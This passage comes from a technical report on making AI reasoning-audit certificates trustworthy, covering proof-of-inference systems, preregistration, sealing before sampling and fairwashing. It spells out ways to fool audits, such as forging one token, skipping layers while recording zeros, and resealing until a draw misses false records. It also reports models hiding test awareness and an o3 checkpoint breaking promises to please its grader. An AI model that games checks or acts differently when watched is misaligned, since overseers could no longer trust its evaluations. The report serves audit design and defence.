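To make such a proof, software turns the run into a vast set of equations, one for each small calculation. The host commits to the weights and the intermediate values, and the verifier's program tests random combinations of the equations. As in Freivalds' check, an error is very likely to make a random combination fail, so the verifier doesn't need to repeat the run. The verifier needs the prompt, the answer, the proof and the commitment to the weights, and has to trust the cryptography, the checking program and the translation of the model into equations.

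Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample* that the commitment identifies particular weights, not a product name. Anyone can compute the commitment for an open model from its published files. For GPT-4o, OpenAI would have to publish the commitment, and the verifier would have to trust that it belongs to the model customers use.

The equations that a proof system checks must hold exactly, but floating-point results vary with the order of the additions. Most proof systems therefore use a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Its answers can differ from the original's, so a certificate has to record which version the auditor tested.

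### Sampled Layerwise Proofs

Proving an entire run takes far more work than the run itself. In September 2026, Lim and Yong introduced Sampled Layerwise Proofs, which reduce the work by proving only some parts of the computation. The method has six steps:

1. The host makes a whole-number version of the model and commits to its weights. It does this only once.
2. It runs the prompt and divides the computation into parts. For Llama-2-70B, an older open model from Meta, there are 163: one for the input, one for the output and 161 in between.
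3. It commits to the activations at every boundary between parts. Neighbouring parts share a boundary, so the host can't give one part an input that differs from the previous part's output.
4. Only then does a random draw select some of the inner parts. The host must prove these as well as the input and output parts.
5. For each of these parts, the host proves that the committed input leads to the committed output.
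6. The verifier works out for itself how the computation divides and which parts the draw selected. It rejects the proof if any expected part is missing, and it checks the input and output parts against the prompt and the answer.

For Llama-2-70B, committing and proving took 1,259 seconds, or about 21 minutes, with five parts proved, three of them chosen at random. This excludes the 13.5 hours that the whole-number model took to run, even though the test allowed at most eight tokens. The run was slow mainly because the software was unoptimised. On the much smaller TinyLlama, Lim and Yong also proved all 47 parts, which took 1,256 seconds, compared with 277 seconds for seven.

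The proof does not cover the arithmetic in the other parts. If one part among 161 is false, a sample of three has less than a 2% chance of including it, so the proof gives weak protection for a single important answer. The chance is even lower if the host can keep resealing the run until it gets a favourable draw.

The whole-number version's output also differs noticeably from the original's. In the TinyLlama test, the two versions produced the same next token at 84.8–84.9% of 334,705 positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. Small disagreements add up as a model generates text, and the two versions produced the same eight tokens for only five of 16 short prompts. Lim and Yong didn't measure the agreement for Llama-2-70B.

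An early converted version of TinyLlama wrote nonsense because the conversion left too little precision in the activations passed between layers. A proof of one of those runs could still have been valid, but it would have shown only that the committed model wrote the nonsense, not that this model behaved like the original TinyLlama.

Lim and Yong can also pack several prompts into one proof, which would suit an audit with many probes. Twelve requests together took 182 seconds, and a single one took about 99. But a prompt's place in the pack can change the model's output, because positions and rounding differ slightly. If the original Alex prompt is always first and the altered one second, the two runs differ in more than P2, so the auditor should swap their places and check that the verdict stays the same.

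### FlashProve-Next

FlashProve-Next, published in November 2026 by Song, an independent researcher, instead lets the host keep serving the model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and uses a proof that allows for rounding.

The host first commits to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts, rule for choosing tokens, and limits on the rounding error of each operation. While the model answers, software records the inputs and outputs of its main operations. The host then commits to this record, after which a random draw selects operations and tokens to check. For each selected operation, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded input and tests whether the recorded output matches it within the rounding limit. Because every check starts from a recorded input, errors don't build up from one layer to the next.

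The limits have to match the GPU software. Song checked 3,024 rows for two operations in honest runs of Qwen3-0.6B, using the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used library. In 2,268 of those rows, the runs exceeded the limits, by up to 31 times, so an honest host would have failed its own proof. Changing the settings fixed this and reduced serving speed by 1–3%. On newer GPUs, Song found no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations from five models.

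Checking each operation separately also left a loophole. Any matrix multiplied by zeros gives zeros, so a host could skip half the layers, record zeros for them and pass nearly every check. In one test, this skipped 38% of the computation, but the checks flagged only about 0.01%. Song therefore counts an operation as wrong if anything shortly before it in the chain is wrong. Under that rule, 98.7% of the computation counted as wrong when the host used the same trick. A more elaborate version of the trick still works, and Song's guarantee doesn't cover it.

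Developers often add instructions that customers can't see. If those instructions changed between the two runs of the Alex puzzle, the answers might differ for a reason unrelated to P2. FlashProve-Next commits to the instructions, so a verifier can confirm, without reading them, that both runs used the same ones.

The proof also covers hidden reasoning without revealing it. The verifier learns that the committed model wrote some hidden trace before its answer, but not whether that trace contains S1. If a developer releases only a summary of the reasoning, as OpenAI does, another model may have written it. FlashProve-Next doesn't currently cover these summaries, so an auditor who finds S1 in one can't yet tie S1 to the model under test.

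Proving one reply from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450.2 seconds. Including preparation, the total was about 103 times as long as it took to write the reply. That reply contained no hidden reasoning. Proving a reply with 116 hidden tokens took 3,877.7 seconds, but that test used an older version of the software, a less powerful GPU and about twice as many samples. Song suggests proving only about 1% of replies to limit the computation. Song hasn't yet completed the mathematical proof that the faster version keeps the weights and hidden text secret.

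### A forged word and the default thresholds

By default, FlashProve-Next tolerates errors in operations that make up just under half of the total compute. It also tolerates just under half of the tokens being chosen in a way that breaks the selection rule. A host that deviates in every reply can still pass if it stays below both limits.

Song chose these thresholds to catch hosts that save money. A host that uses a cheaper model for a whole reply gets most of the computation wrong, far more than the thresholds allow. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, the verifier rejected all 13 attempts to cheat, including compressed weights, skipped layers and a changed hidden prompt. It also rejected a reply that Song had edited after the host committed to it.

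A developer who wants to fake an audit result doesn't need to save money, so they could run the right model at full cost and force a single token. S1 would then continue with the start of "glumpus" instead of "tumpus", and the model would complete the word and carry on from there. One forced token in a trace of 40 is an error rate of 2.5%. Song states that the system doesn't protect against small changes like this. Lowering both thresholds to 10% would make proving about 6.6 times as expensive and still let the forged word pass, so an audit needs a proof that covers every token.

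### What a full proof costs

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that provides this evidence for open models. The system defines a whole-number version of the model in which the prompt, the weights and a seed determine every token. It then proves that this version produced the entire reply, including where it stopped, so forcing even one token would make the proof fail.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
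|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 parts, at most 8 tokens | 1,259 s | 46 s | 4.3 MiB |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 153 random samples from one reply | 450 s | 11 s | 8 MiB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | Every step for 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s | 134.8 MiB |

The methods can't be ranked by these times because the systems ran on different hardware and prove different things. Lim and Yong made their proofs on ordinary processors, while Song and Solberg used GPUs. FlashProve-Next also does extra work to keep the weights and prompts secret, which Sable doesn't attempt. Still, Sable shows that a full proof of a medium-sized model is now affordable. Solberg reports that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The claim about S1 and P2 requires ten runs on each of two prompts. Even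 at 6.4 cents per run, proving all 20 would cost about $1.28.

Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights entirely, so Sable suits only open models. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, hides the weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that its overhead is 70 to 95 times. Solberg describes the use of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters, where each proof is about 18.8 MB.

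FlashProve's default proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser standard than requiring each token to be the most likely one. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and if someone cuts a reply short, the shortened version still passes. An auditor would have to use the optional setting and find out whether its looser standard would accept "glumpus".

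Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B also doesn't fully match the original. The two chose the same next token at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. Sable's Qwen3 versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school arithmetic, so the differences may often be harmless. But similar scores don't guarantee that the two versions depend on the same premises. The auditor should run the probes on both and report how often the verdicts agree. The proof would then cover the verdicts on the whole-number version, and the comparison would be evidence about the original.

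### Why a proved run can still be unfaithful

With full proofs of both runs, the Alex certificate would no longer depend on the auditor's honesty about the outputs. The verifier would know that the committed model wrote "Alex is a tumpus" for the original prompt and "Alex is a glumpus" for the altered one. Neither the auditor nor the host could have edited either sentence.

A proof of the original run alone would add no evidence about whether the answer depended on the premises. If the model guessed "yes" and wrote S1 and S2 without using them, its host could prove that run as easily as one in which the model derived the answer from them, because the arithmetic is correct in both cases. The verifier still needs a good probe to tell the two apart.

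Proving which model gave the answers also doesn't correct a faulty probe. Nakamura's first audit of Claude Sonnet 4 used broken prompts and scored the model's correct objections to them as failures. If Anthropic had proved that every reply came from Claude, the audit would still have marked those objections as failures.

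## Protecting the certificate against gaming

A certificate for the Alex puzzle can include a cryptographic proof of every run it reports and still be misleading. The auditor may have published only the runs that looked best. The developer may have known the prompts in advance and prepared the model for them. Or the model may detect that the puzzle is a test and follow the premises more closely than it does for ordinary users. The proofs can't rule out any of these problems, because they show only that the published runs are genuine.

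### Registering the plan and reporting every run

Suppose a model that ignores P2 still leaves out S1 in one run out of ten. Three runs in a row without S1 would then look like strong evidence that the model depends on P2. But even if the model ignores P2, an auditor who keeps repeating the probe will see such a streak after about 1,100 runs on average, and could publish only those three runs.

Selection can also happen without intent to deceive. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, examined whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. The 2,430 versions of the experiment differed in model, prompt, questions and treatment of outliers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some none and some the reverse. A researcher could report three models that happen to agree and call the result robust.

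The remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting any data. Adapted to a reasoning audit, Vaccaro's template would fix:

- the model snapshot, its settings, and the full text of every prompt or the program that will generate the prompts
- the number of runs for each prompt and the pass mark
- the treatment of refusals, errors and unreadable outputs, including when the auditor may retry
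- the pilot history, meaning the prompts and models the auditor tried before settling on the plan

The certificate has to account for every planned run. Suppose the claim requires "Alex is a glumpus" in at least 9 of 10 runs, and the model writes it six times and refuses to answer four times. The score is six out of ten if refusals count as failures, but six out of six if the auditor drops them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks for a publicly verifiable plan timestamped before the evaluation existed.

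Horton and colleagues object that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for a favourable version, which seems right. A harder objection to answer is that an auditor can experiment in private and register only what worked. The plan is supposed to include the pilot history, but a dishonest auditor can omit parts of it. If the host signs a numbered receipt for each request, gaps in the numbers will expose missing runs, unless the auditor used a second account.

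### Sealing before sampling

A certificate might contain 50 claims, each about one step and one premise, when the verifier can afford to check only ten in full. The ten are good evidence about the other 40 only if nobody knew which ten the verifier would check while it was still possible to change the records. An audit can arrange this as follows:

1. The auditor registers the plan, and the developer commits to the model and its hidden instructions.
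2. A public source of randomness publishes an unpredictable number at a time fixed in advance. A program uses it to generate the puzzles, including the invented words, the order of the premises and the replacements.
3. The auditor makes every run in the plan and publishes a hash of each record. These hashes are the seal.
4. A second public random number selects ten claims.
5. The auditor reveals the records for those claims, with proofs that the named model produced them. The verifier works out the selection independently and rejects the certificate if any selected record is missing, doesn't match its hash or fails the check.

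Fresh puzzles protect against a developer who has trained the model on known ones, such as the prompts in Nakamura's public release. They also make private pilots less useful for gaming the audit, because the auditor can't choose individual prompts that happened to work. The auditor can still choose a type of test that favours the model, though.

If no public source is available, the tested party and the verifier can produce the random number together. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the tested party commits to one number, the verifier sends another, and the sum determines the samples. Neither side can control the sum alone. But a later reader can't tell whether the two sides colluded, so a public source is better for a certificate that strangers will use.

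Sealing also helps when the check requires human judgement, as with a medical opinion. In *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), several auditors vote on each segment of a reasoning trace. Each auditor submits a hash of their vote before anyone reveals theirs, so nobody can copy another auditor's vote or change their own. Huang and colleagues designed the system to reach the right result even if up to 30% of the participants are malicious. But the votes concern only what the trace says, so an honest panel could approve S1 and S2 even if the model never used them.

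### Why the order matters

If the draw came before the seal, a dishonest auditor would need only ten good records. A less obvious mistake is to calculate the draw from the seal itself. Cryptographers often do this so that anyone can recompute the selection without an outside source of randomness. But whoever makes the seal sees the selection immediately. If the selection includes a false record, they can change an irrelevant detail, reseal the records and get a new selection.

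Lim and Yong measured this attack on their sampled proofs, which check only some parts of a model's computation. They falsified one value in a GPT-2 run, which made two of the 25 inner parts wrong. A single draw of ten parts should catch at least one of them 65% of the time. An attacker who could retry needed three attempts on average to get a draw that missed both, and never more than 16 in 200 trials. Each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, so the longest search took about a fifth of a second. When the seal was fixed before the draw, 33.9% of 2,000 draws missed both wrong parts, close to the expected 35%.

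An outside registry can prevent this attack by accepting only one sealed commitment per request, before anyone learns the random number. The registry gives each request an identifier tied to the model, the prompt, the claimed answer and the sampling rules. The attack becomes possible again if the registry accepts several seals and lets the tested party choose between them later, if a retry counts as a new request, or if the tested party can choose which published random number to use. Lim and Yong built the software for sealing and checking but not the registry, so a certificate also needs the registry's signed record that the seal came before the random number.

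A party that can't retry may instead refuse to reveal the selected records and blame a server fault. If it can then start again, it has gained a retry. The plan should therefore set a deadline for revealing the records and count a missed deadline as a failed check. The certificate should list every registered request, including any that the auditor abandoned.

### What a sample can miss

Let M be the number of claims the draw can select, b the number that are false and s the number the verifier tests. The chance of missing every false claim is

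P(miss) = C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The top counts the samples that contain only true claims, and the bottom counts all possible samples. The formula assumes that every sample is equally likely and that the check never accepts a false claim.

In Lim and Yong's test on Llama-2-70B, the draw selected three of 161 parts. If one part is false, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent draws of three parts each.

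Suppose five claims in the 50-claim certificate are false and the verifier tests ten at random. The chance of missing all five is C(45, 10) / C(50, 10), or about 31%. Testing 22 claims brings it below 5%, but if only one claim is false, the verifier has to test 48 to get below 5%. Sampling is therefore good at detecting widespread fabrication but bad at finding a single false claim. The verifier should always check any claim that the whole certificate depends on, such as the claim that the final answer depended on P2, as Lim and Yong do with the input and output parts.

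Larger samples give little protection if the auditor can redraw the sample. With 22 of the 50 claims tested, an auditor would need about 22 draws on average to get a sample that misses all five false claims. At the speed measured on GPT-2, this would take 0.27 seconds.

A penalty can partly make up for a small sample. To deter someone who cares only about the average payoff, the penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection. This minimum is about 1.5 times the gain in the example with five false claims, but almost 54 times in the Llama example.

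### Misleading explanations for auditors

Research on automated decisions about loans and parole has studied dishonest companies for longer. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) uses its title to mean creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values. The paper describes a hypothetical company that uses an unfair model but shows the auditor a simpler one that supposedly explains how the real model works.

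Their program searches for short lists of if-then rules and gives each list a penalty:

(1 − β) × disagreement with the real model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Unfairness here means the difference in how often two groups get a given decision. Raising β makes the search favour lists that look fairer, and λ keeps the lists short. On US census data and Florida criminal records, the program found lists that closely matched the real model's decisions but were considerably less unfair. The company can then show the auditor whichever list suits it best.

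Checking that the explanation matches the decisions is a poor defence. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that fairwashed explanations also agreed well with decisions about people whose data was not used to build them, and even with other models' decisions. The trace for the Alex puzzle has the same weakness, since S1 and S2 agree with "yes" whether or not the model used them. A developer that releases only summaries of its model's traces could make the reasoning look more orderly than it was. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible even if all the decisions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations produced after the decisions.

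*ExpProof* deals with the problem by making the company commit to its model and prove that it produced the explanation by running LIME on that model with the agreed settings. LIME explains one decision by sampling similar cases and fitting a simple formula to the model's answers. For small neural networks, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to make and 0.12 seconds to check. The commitment and proof prevent the company from switching models or choosing convenient samples, but even a correctly computed LIME explanation is only an approximation. A reasoning audit avoids that limitation by testing the model's own answers to changed prompts.

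A company can also mislead an auditor through its choice of data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes attacks in which a company supplies a sample that looks representative but hides the bias. In a medical audit, the developer therefore shouldn't choose the patients. The auditor can also compare data from two sources, as *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes. For a language model, this could mean repeating some of the probes through an ordinary customer account and recording both sets of answers.

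### Models that recognise a test

Ordinary users don't ask about wumpuses, so a model could easily tell that the Alex puzzle is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest tested model scored highest in its family. All three companies have since released stronger models.

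A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or may notice the test without writing that down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 detected tests at a rate of 12.5% and version 4.6 at 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so an auditor who searched only the traces would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

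Donnelly and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. When told that it belonged to a model family with this habit, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on a general-knowledge exam, 63.2% on a set of reasoning problems and 14.8% in conversations from real users. None of the three kinds of tool they used to read the model's activations could reliably predict which answers would contain the symbol. So even an auditor with the model's weights can't yet rule out that the model has recognised a test without saying so.

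It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its trace suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The difference may have arisen because the model suspected a test more often when the danger was obvious, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. A certificate needs a "no verdict" option for such cases.

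Li and colleagues recommend reporting test awareness alongside an evaluation's results. In a medical audit, the auditor can reduce test awareness by taking real patient records and changing one fact in a copy. The original and altered prompts should look equally like tests. If a clumsy edit makes the altered prompt look more like a test, the model's answer may change for that reason and not because of the new fact. The auditor could ask the model, in a separate conversation, to rate how much each prompt looks like a test, and put both ratings in the certificate.

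### When passing the check becomes a training target

If customers start to demand certificates, developers will have a reason to train models to pass the audit. A model can pass Nakamura's test for P2 just by repeating the new word in S1, and it could learn to do that while choosing its answer in some other way. The certificate's claim would be true, because S1 would depend on P2, but it would no longer be good evidence that the model reasons from its premises. A mediation test, which changes S1 and checks whether the answer changes, could detect this until developers trained models on that test as well.

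A model's audit scores can become misleading even if the developer never rewards it for passing. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which traits that were not part of the reward became more common if they tended to occur in rewarded answers. A developer who rewards neat, step-by-step answers might therefore raise a model's audit scores without improving how it uses premises.

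*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, suggests that the problem can be more fundamental. It tests whether reinforcement learning teaches models to please the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. This is hard to observe, because a model that tries to please the grader usually behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developer wants. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader by training two copies on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

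Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The researchers did this with versions from early and late in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
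| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The tested versions were intermediate, so the rates may not apply to released models.

The experiment is like a premise test, but it changes a belief stored in the model's weights instead of a sentence in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues chose this method partly because models can recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the style users preferred.

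A model like the late version might use its premises carefully only when a check seems likely. More training on the check may not fix this, because a model that merely satisfies the checker earns the same reward as one that reasons from its premises. The certificate should therefore include the developer's signed statement of whether the audit's prompts, types of probe or checker played any part in training. The auditor should also keep at least one type of probe secret until the developer has committed to the model. If the model does much better on the published types than on an equally difficult secret one, it may have learned to pass the check.

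### What no record can exclude

Even a perfectly recorded audit covers only the questions the auditor asked. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that replaces its model after an auditor has questioned it. The new model must give the same answers to the auditor's questions but can answer everything else differently. The paper proves that if the company's models are flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions protects the auditor better than choosing at random, because the answers to some questions then reveal nothing about the answers to others. The theorem is about models that make yes-or-no decisions and a measure of group fairness, but large language models are also very flexible.

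A commitment to the weights, with proofs that later answers came from them, would prevent the company from replacing the model. But the same model can still treat some inputs differently from others. Suppose it follows the premises in every medical case except those that mention one rare drug, which make up one case in 10,000. An audit of 300 random cases would include none of them about 97% of the time.

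A record also can't show that nothing happened outside it. The auditor may have piloted the tests from another account, or the developer may have learned about the secret probes from someone on the audit team. The developer's statement about training could also be false. A signature makes the developer accountable if evidence of the lie comes out later, but the verifier can't detect the lie from the certificate.

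## A complete certificate at three levels of access, and its cost

The table below summarises a full certificate for a hypothetical audit of the Alex puzzle. The audit keeps the earlier claim about S1 and P2 on GPT-4o and extends the tests to all four premises. The last column gives the closest match on the Universal Assurance Card, a record that Koomullil wants AI systems to attach to each reply in high-stakes uses.

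| Field | Entry for the Alex puzzle | Closest field on Koomullil's card |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | S1 depends directly on P2, for this prompt only | None |
| Model and settings | GPT-4o, snapshot of 6 August 2024, temperature 0 | Hash of the model version |
| Full prompt | P1 to P4, the question and all instructions, word for word | Hash of the prompt template |
| Original output | Every reply to the original prompt, in full | None |
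| Probe rule and seed | Three kinds of change to each premise, with new words drawn from a public random number | None |
| Probe outputs | Every altered prompt and the reply to it | Number of paraphrases that changed the answer |
| Parser | The program that puts steps into standard form, and its hash | Version of the checking software |
| Verdict rule | For S1 and P2, the expected sentence in at least 9 of 10 runs on each prompt; for other pairs, a majority of three | A separate acceptance policy |
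| Error rate and coverage | How often identical runs differed, and how many pairs were unreadable, refused or untested | Calibration gap and list of unverified parts |
| Derivation | The Lean proof, and a counterexample for each needed premise | Hash of the underlying certificates |
| Internal evidence | Patching results, or "none" | None |
| Commitments and times | Hashes of the plan and of each record, publication times, and any receipts or proofs from the host | Issue time and hash of the sources |
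| Trusted base | Every person, program and assumption the verifier has to rely on | Human signatures and list of unverified parts |
| Expiry | The last day for a rerun, and the changes that end the claim | Expiry time |

The certificate should name whoever set the pass mark in the verdict rule, so that someone can answer questions about it. A verifier could accept every output in the Alex certificate and still ask why the pass mark is nine runs out of ten. Similarly, in one of Jülich's examples, a citizen accepts a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms but asks why the threshold for serious corruption is $500,000.

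The rule also has to cover ties. Nakamura's parser could read the relevant step in 95.3% of cases for the original outputs, but in only 69.2% after a local substitution. If an auditor plans three local runs for a premise and the parser can't read one of them, the other two may disagree, in which case the right entry is "no verdict".

S2 should also depend on S1, but changing a premise doesn't test that directly. The auditor would have to alter S1 inside the model's own text and let the model continue. Pasting the altered line into a new prompt isn't equivalent, because the model then reads it as something the user wrote. An auditor without deeper access has to list this dependence as untested in the coverage field.

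### What the assurance card leaves out

Koomullil's card describes a single answer. It records how much of the answer the sources support or contradict, whether rewording the question changes the answer, and whether any proposed action is safe. It then gives one of four verdicts:

- Certified: every required check passed.
- Partial: the system sent the answer with a list of parts it couldn't verify.
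- Residue: the system removed the claims it couldn't certify and sent the rest.
- Abstain: the system gave reasons instead of an answer.

A short rule tests whether the verdict fits the other fields. A "certified" card must have no unverified parts or contradicted claims, its case must be within the system's scope, and two safety checks must have passed. The rule does not check the expiry time or the share of the answer that has no evidence either way. A card could therefore pass as "certified" after it had expired, or when the sources supported none of the answer.

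Koomullil leaves those checks to an acceptance policy, which each organisation publishes for its own use. The sample policy for clinical use requires that sources support at least 95% of the answer and contradict at most 1%, and that the card be no more than 24 hours old. The sample policy for creative writing accepts any amount of contradiction.

Koomullil's clinical example would fail the sample clinical policy. A patient with a heart rhythm disorder and poor kidney function may need a blood thinner. The system breaks its answer into 12 claims and finds that the drug's label contradicts one claim about kidney function. It removes that claim, blocks an order for the standard dose and sends the rest with the verdict "residue". The card shows 92% support, 8% contradiction and a failed safety check, each of which would fail the policy. Koomullil hasn't written the function that applies a policy,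 so it is unclear whether a hospital should judge the original answer or only the claims that remain.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Koomullil has specified the card's format in Lean, but hasn't yet added it to the compiled software, so Lean hasn't checked even the sample cards.

For a reasoning audit, the card's main gap is that it rewards stability but has no field for cases where a change to the puzzle should have altered the answer and didn't. A model that answers yes to every puzzle would score perfectly on the rewording fields, because no paraphrase would change its answer.

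Still, an audit certificate should copy two features of Koomullil's system. The system issues a card for every request, including the failures, and it separates the record from the policy, so a hospital and a regulator can apply different pass marks to the same evidence.

### How many runs an audit needs

The audit uses three kinds of probe: consistent substitution, local substitution and rephrasing. Running each probe three times on each of four premises takes 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 altered runs. Three runs of the original prompt bring the total to 39. An audit of p premises takes 9p + 3 runs. The number of reasoning steps doesn't change this total, because each altered run produces a new version of every step.

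Every comparison uses the same three original runs. Giving each altered run its own original would take 33 more runs, but sharing the originals makes the errors correlated. If one original has unusual wording, it can produce a false vote for every premise at once.

Three repeats are too few for the claim about S1 and P2, which needs ten runs on each of two prompts. The auditor can add seven runs of the original and seven of the local change to P2, which brings the total to 53 runs.

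The rephrasing control uses 12 of the altered runs, which an auditor of artificial puzzles could probably omit. In Nakamura's audit, F1 barely changed (0.724 with the control, 0.722 without it) because the parser already removes most differences in wording. The control is essential for medical prose, where a paraphrase can change the answer about as often as the edit under test.

A medical record with 200 relevant facts would need 9 × 200 + 3 = 1,803 runs, about 46 times as many as the 39 for Alex. Each prompt would be about 50 times as long. At 15 tokens per premise, the model would process 2,340 tokens of premises over the Alex audit and 5.4 million over the medical one.

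Three repeats would again be too few for a statistical test. A ten-step reply would have 2,000 pairs of step and premise. The correction that required seven repeats for 24 pairs requires ten for 2,000, which brings the total to 6,010 runs.

The verifier can reduce this by asking for tests of every premise the reply relies on and a random sample of the others. If the reply relies on 12 premises and the sample adds 20, three repeats take 291 runs. The coverage field would then list the other 168 premises as untested.

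### Three levels of access

How much of the certificate an auditor can complete depends on what the developer provides. The costs below are for the Alex puzzle.

| | Public interface only | Confidential access | Public proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty fields | Internal evidence, hash of the weights, any hidden trace | None for the auditor, but the public sees hashes instead of the weights, traces and patching data | Internal evidence, any hidden trace |
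| What the verifier must trust | The auditor's records and the host's word about the model | The auditor | The cryptography, the checking program and the link between the commitment and the product |
| Cost | 53 runs | 53 runs, 8 to 183 patching runs, and negotiated access | 53 runs, each with a proof |

### With only the public interface

Anyone with an account can send prompts through a developer's API, the interface that lets programs use a model. If each prompt and reply together come to about 100 tokens, the 53 runs use only 5,300 tokens. The larger problem is that current models do much of their reasoning where API users can't see it.

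According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, no setting returns a Claude model's raw trace. Customers can request a summary, which a different model writes. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return no readable reasoning by default, and they return the full trace only in encrypted form. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes returning only the final output by default and summaries on request. Google's *Thought signatures* adds that the API returns the model's internal thought process in encrypted form. OpenAI also releases only summaries for its reasoning models.

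An auditor can still ask for numbered steps in the visible answer and test those. But the model may have already solved the puzzle in its hidden trace and written S1 and S2 afterward. Nakamura avoided this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by leaving extended thinking off, but customers can't turn thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. A simple request may produce no hidden reasoning, in which case the reply has no thinking block, so the auditor should record whether each run had one. If it did, the certificate can claim that the visible S1 changed with P2, but not that S1 was part of the reasoning that led to the answer.

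Asking a model to reveal its hidden reasoning in the answer may not work either, because Anthropic warns that several models may refuse. Hidden reasoning also adds to the cost, because Anthropic charges for every token of it, even when the customer sees none. At 1,000 hidden tokens per run, the Alex audit would use 58,300 tokens instead of 5,300.

The settings field has also become harder to fill in. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the temperature setting as removed from the API version of 21 October 2026, and older versions reject any non-default value for recent models. An auditor therefore can't set a current Claude model's temperature to 0, and has to repeat runs to account for random variation.

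Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains a further restriction on conversations with several turns. With Claude Fable 5.2, the API returns an error if anything before a thinking block has changed. An auditor therefore can't remove a patient's allergy from the first message and keep the model's later reasoning. The auditor can drop the affected thinking blocks, but the probe then changes two things at once, the allergy and the model's earlier reasoning. Probes like those in the Alex audit avoid this problem because each one starts a new conversation.

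On Claude Fable 5.2 and three other models, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can have the model read it. Anthropic introduced this rule to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. If a verifier replays the auditor's conversation from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning and continues without an error. The verifier could easily mistake the different result for a forgery.

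### With confidential access

A developer could let an auditor read the raw traces and run the weights under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could then hash the weights, check whether S1 appears in the hidden trace, and use activation patching to test whether S1 affected the answer.

Patching takes few runs. For S1, the auditor needs a clean run, a donor run and an unrelated donor run, plus five runs at each layer tested, one for the main patch and four for controls. That makes eight runs to test one layer chosen in advance, or 183 to test all the layers of a 36-layer model. Access is likely to be scarcer than compute, as it was for Apollo Research with GPT-6 Astra.

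The public can't check most of this evidence. The auditor could publish a single hash that covers the whole certificate and open individual fields to people entitled to see them, as Koomullil proposes for private data on the assurance card. A regulator might then read the traces while a hospital sees only the verdicts. A verifier who doesn't trust the auditor gains nothing from the confidential fields until someone other than the auditor can open them.

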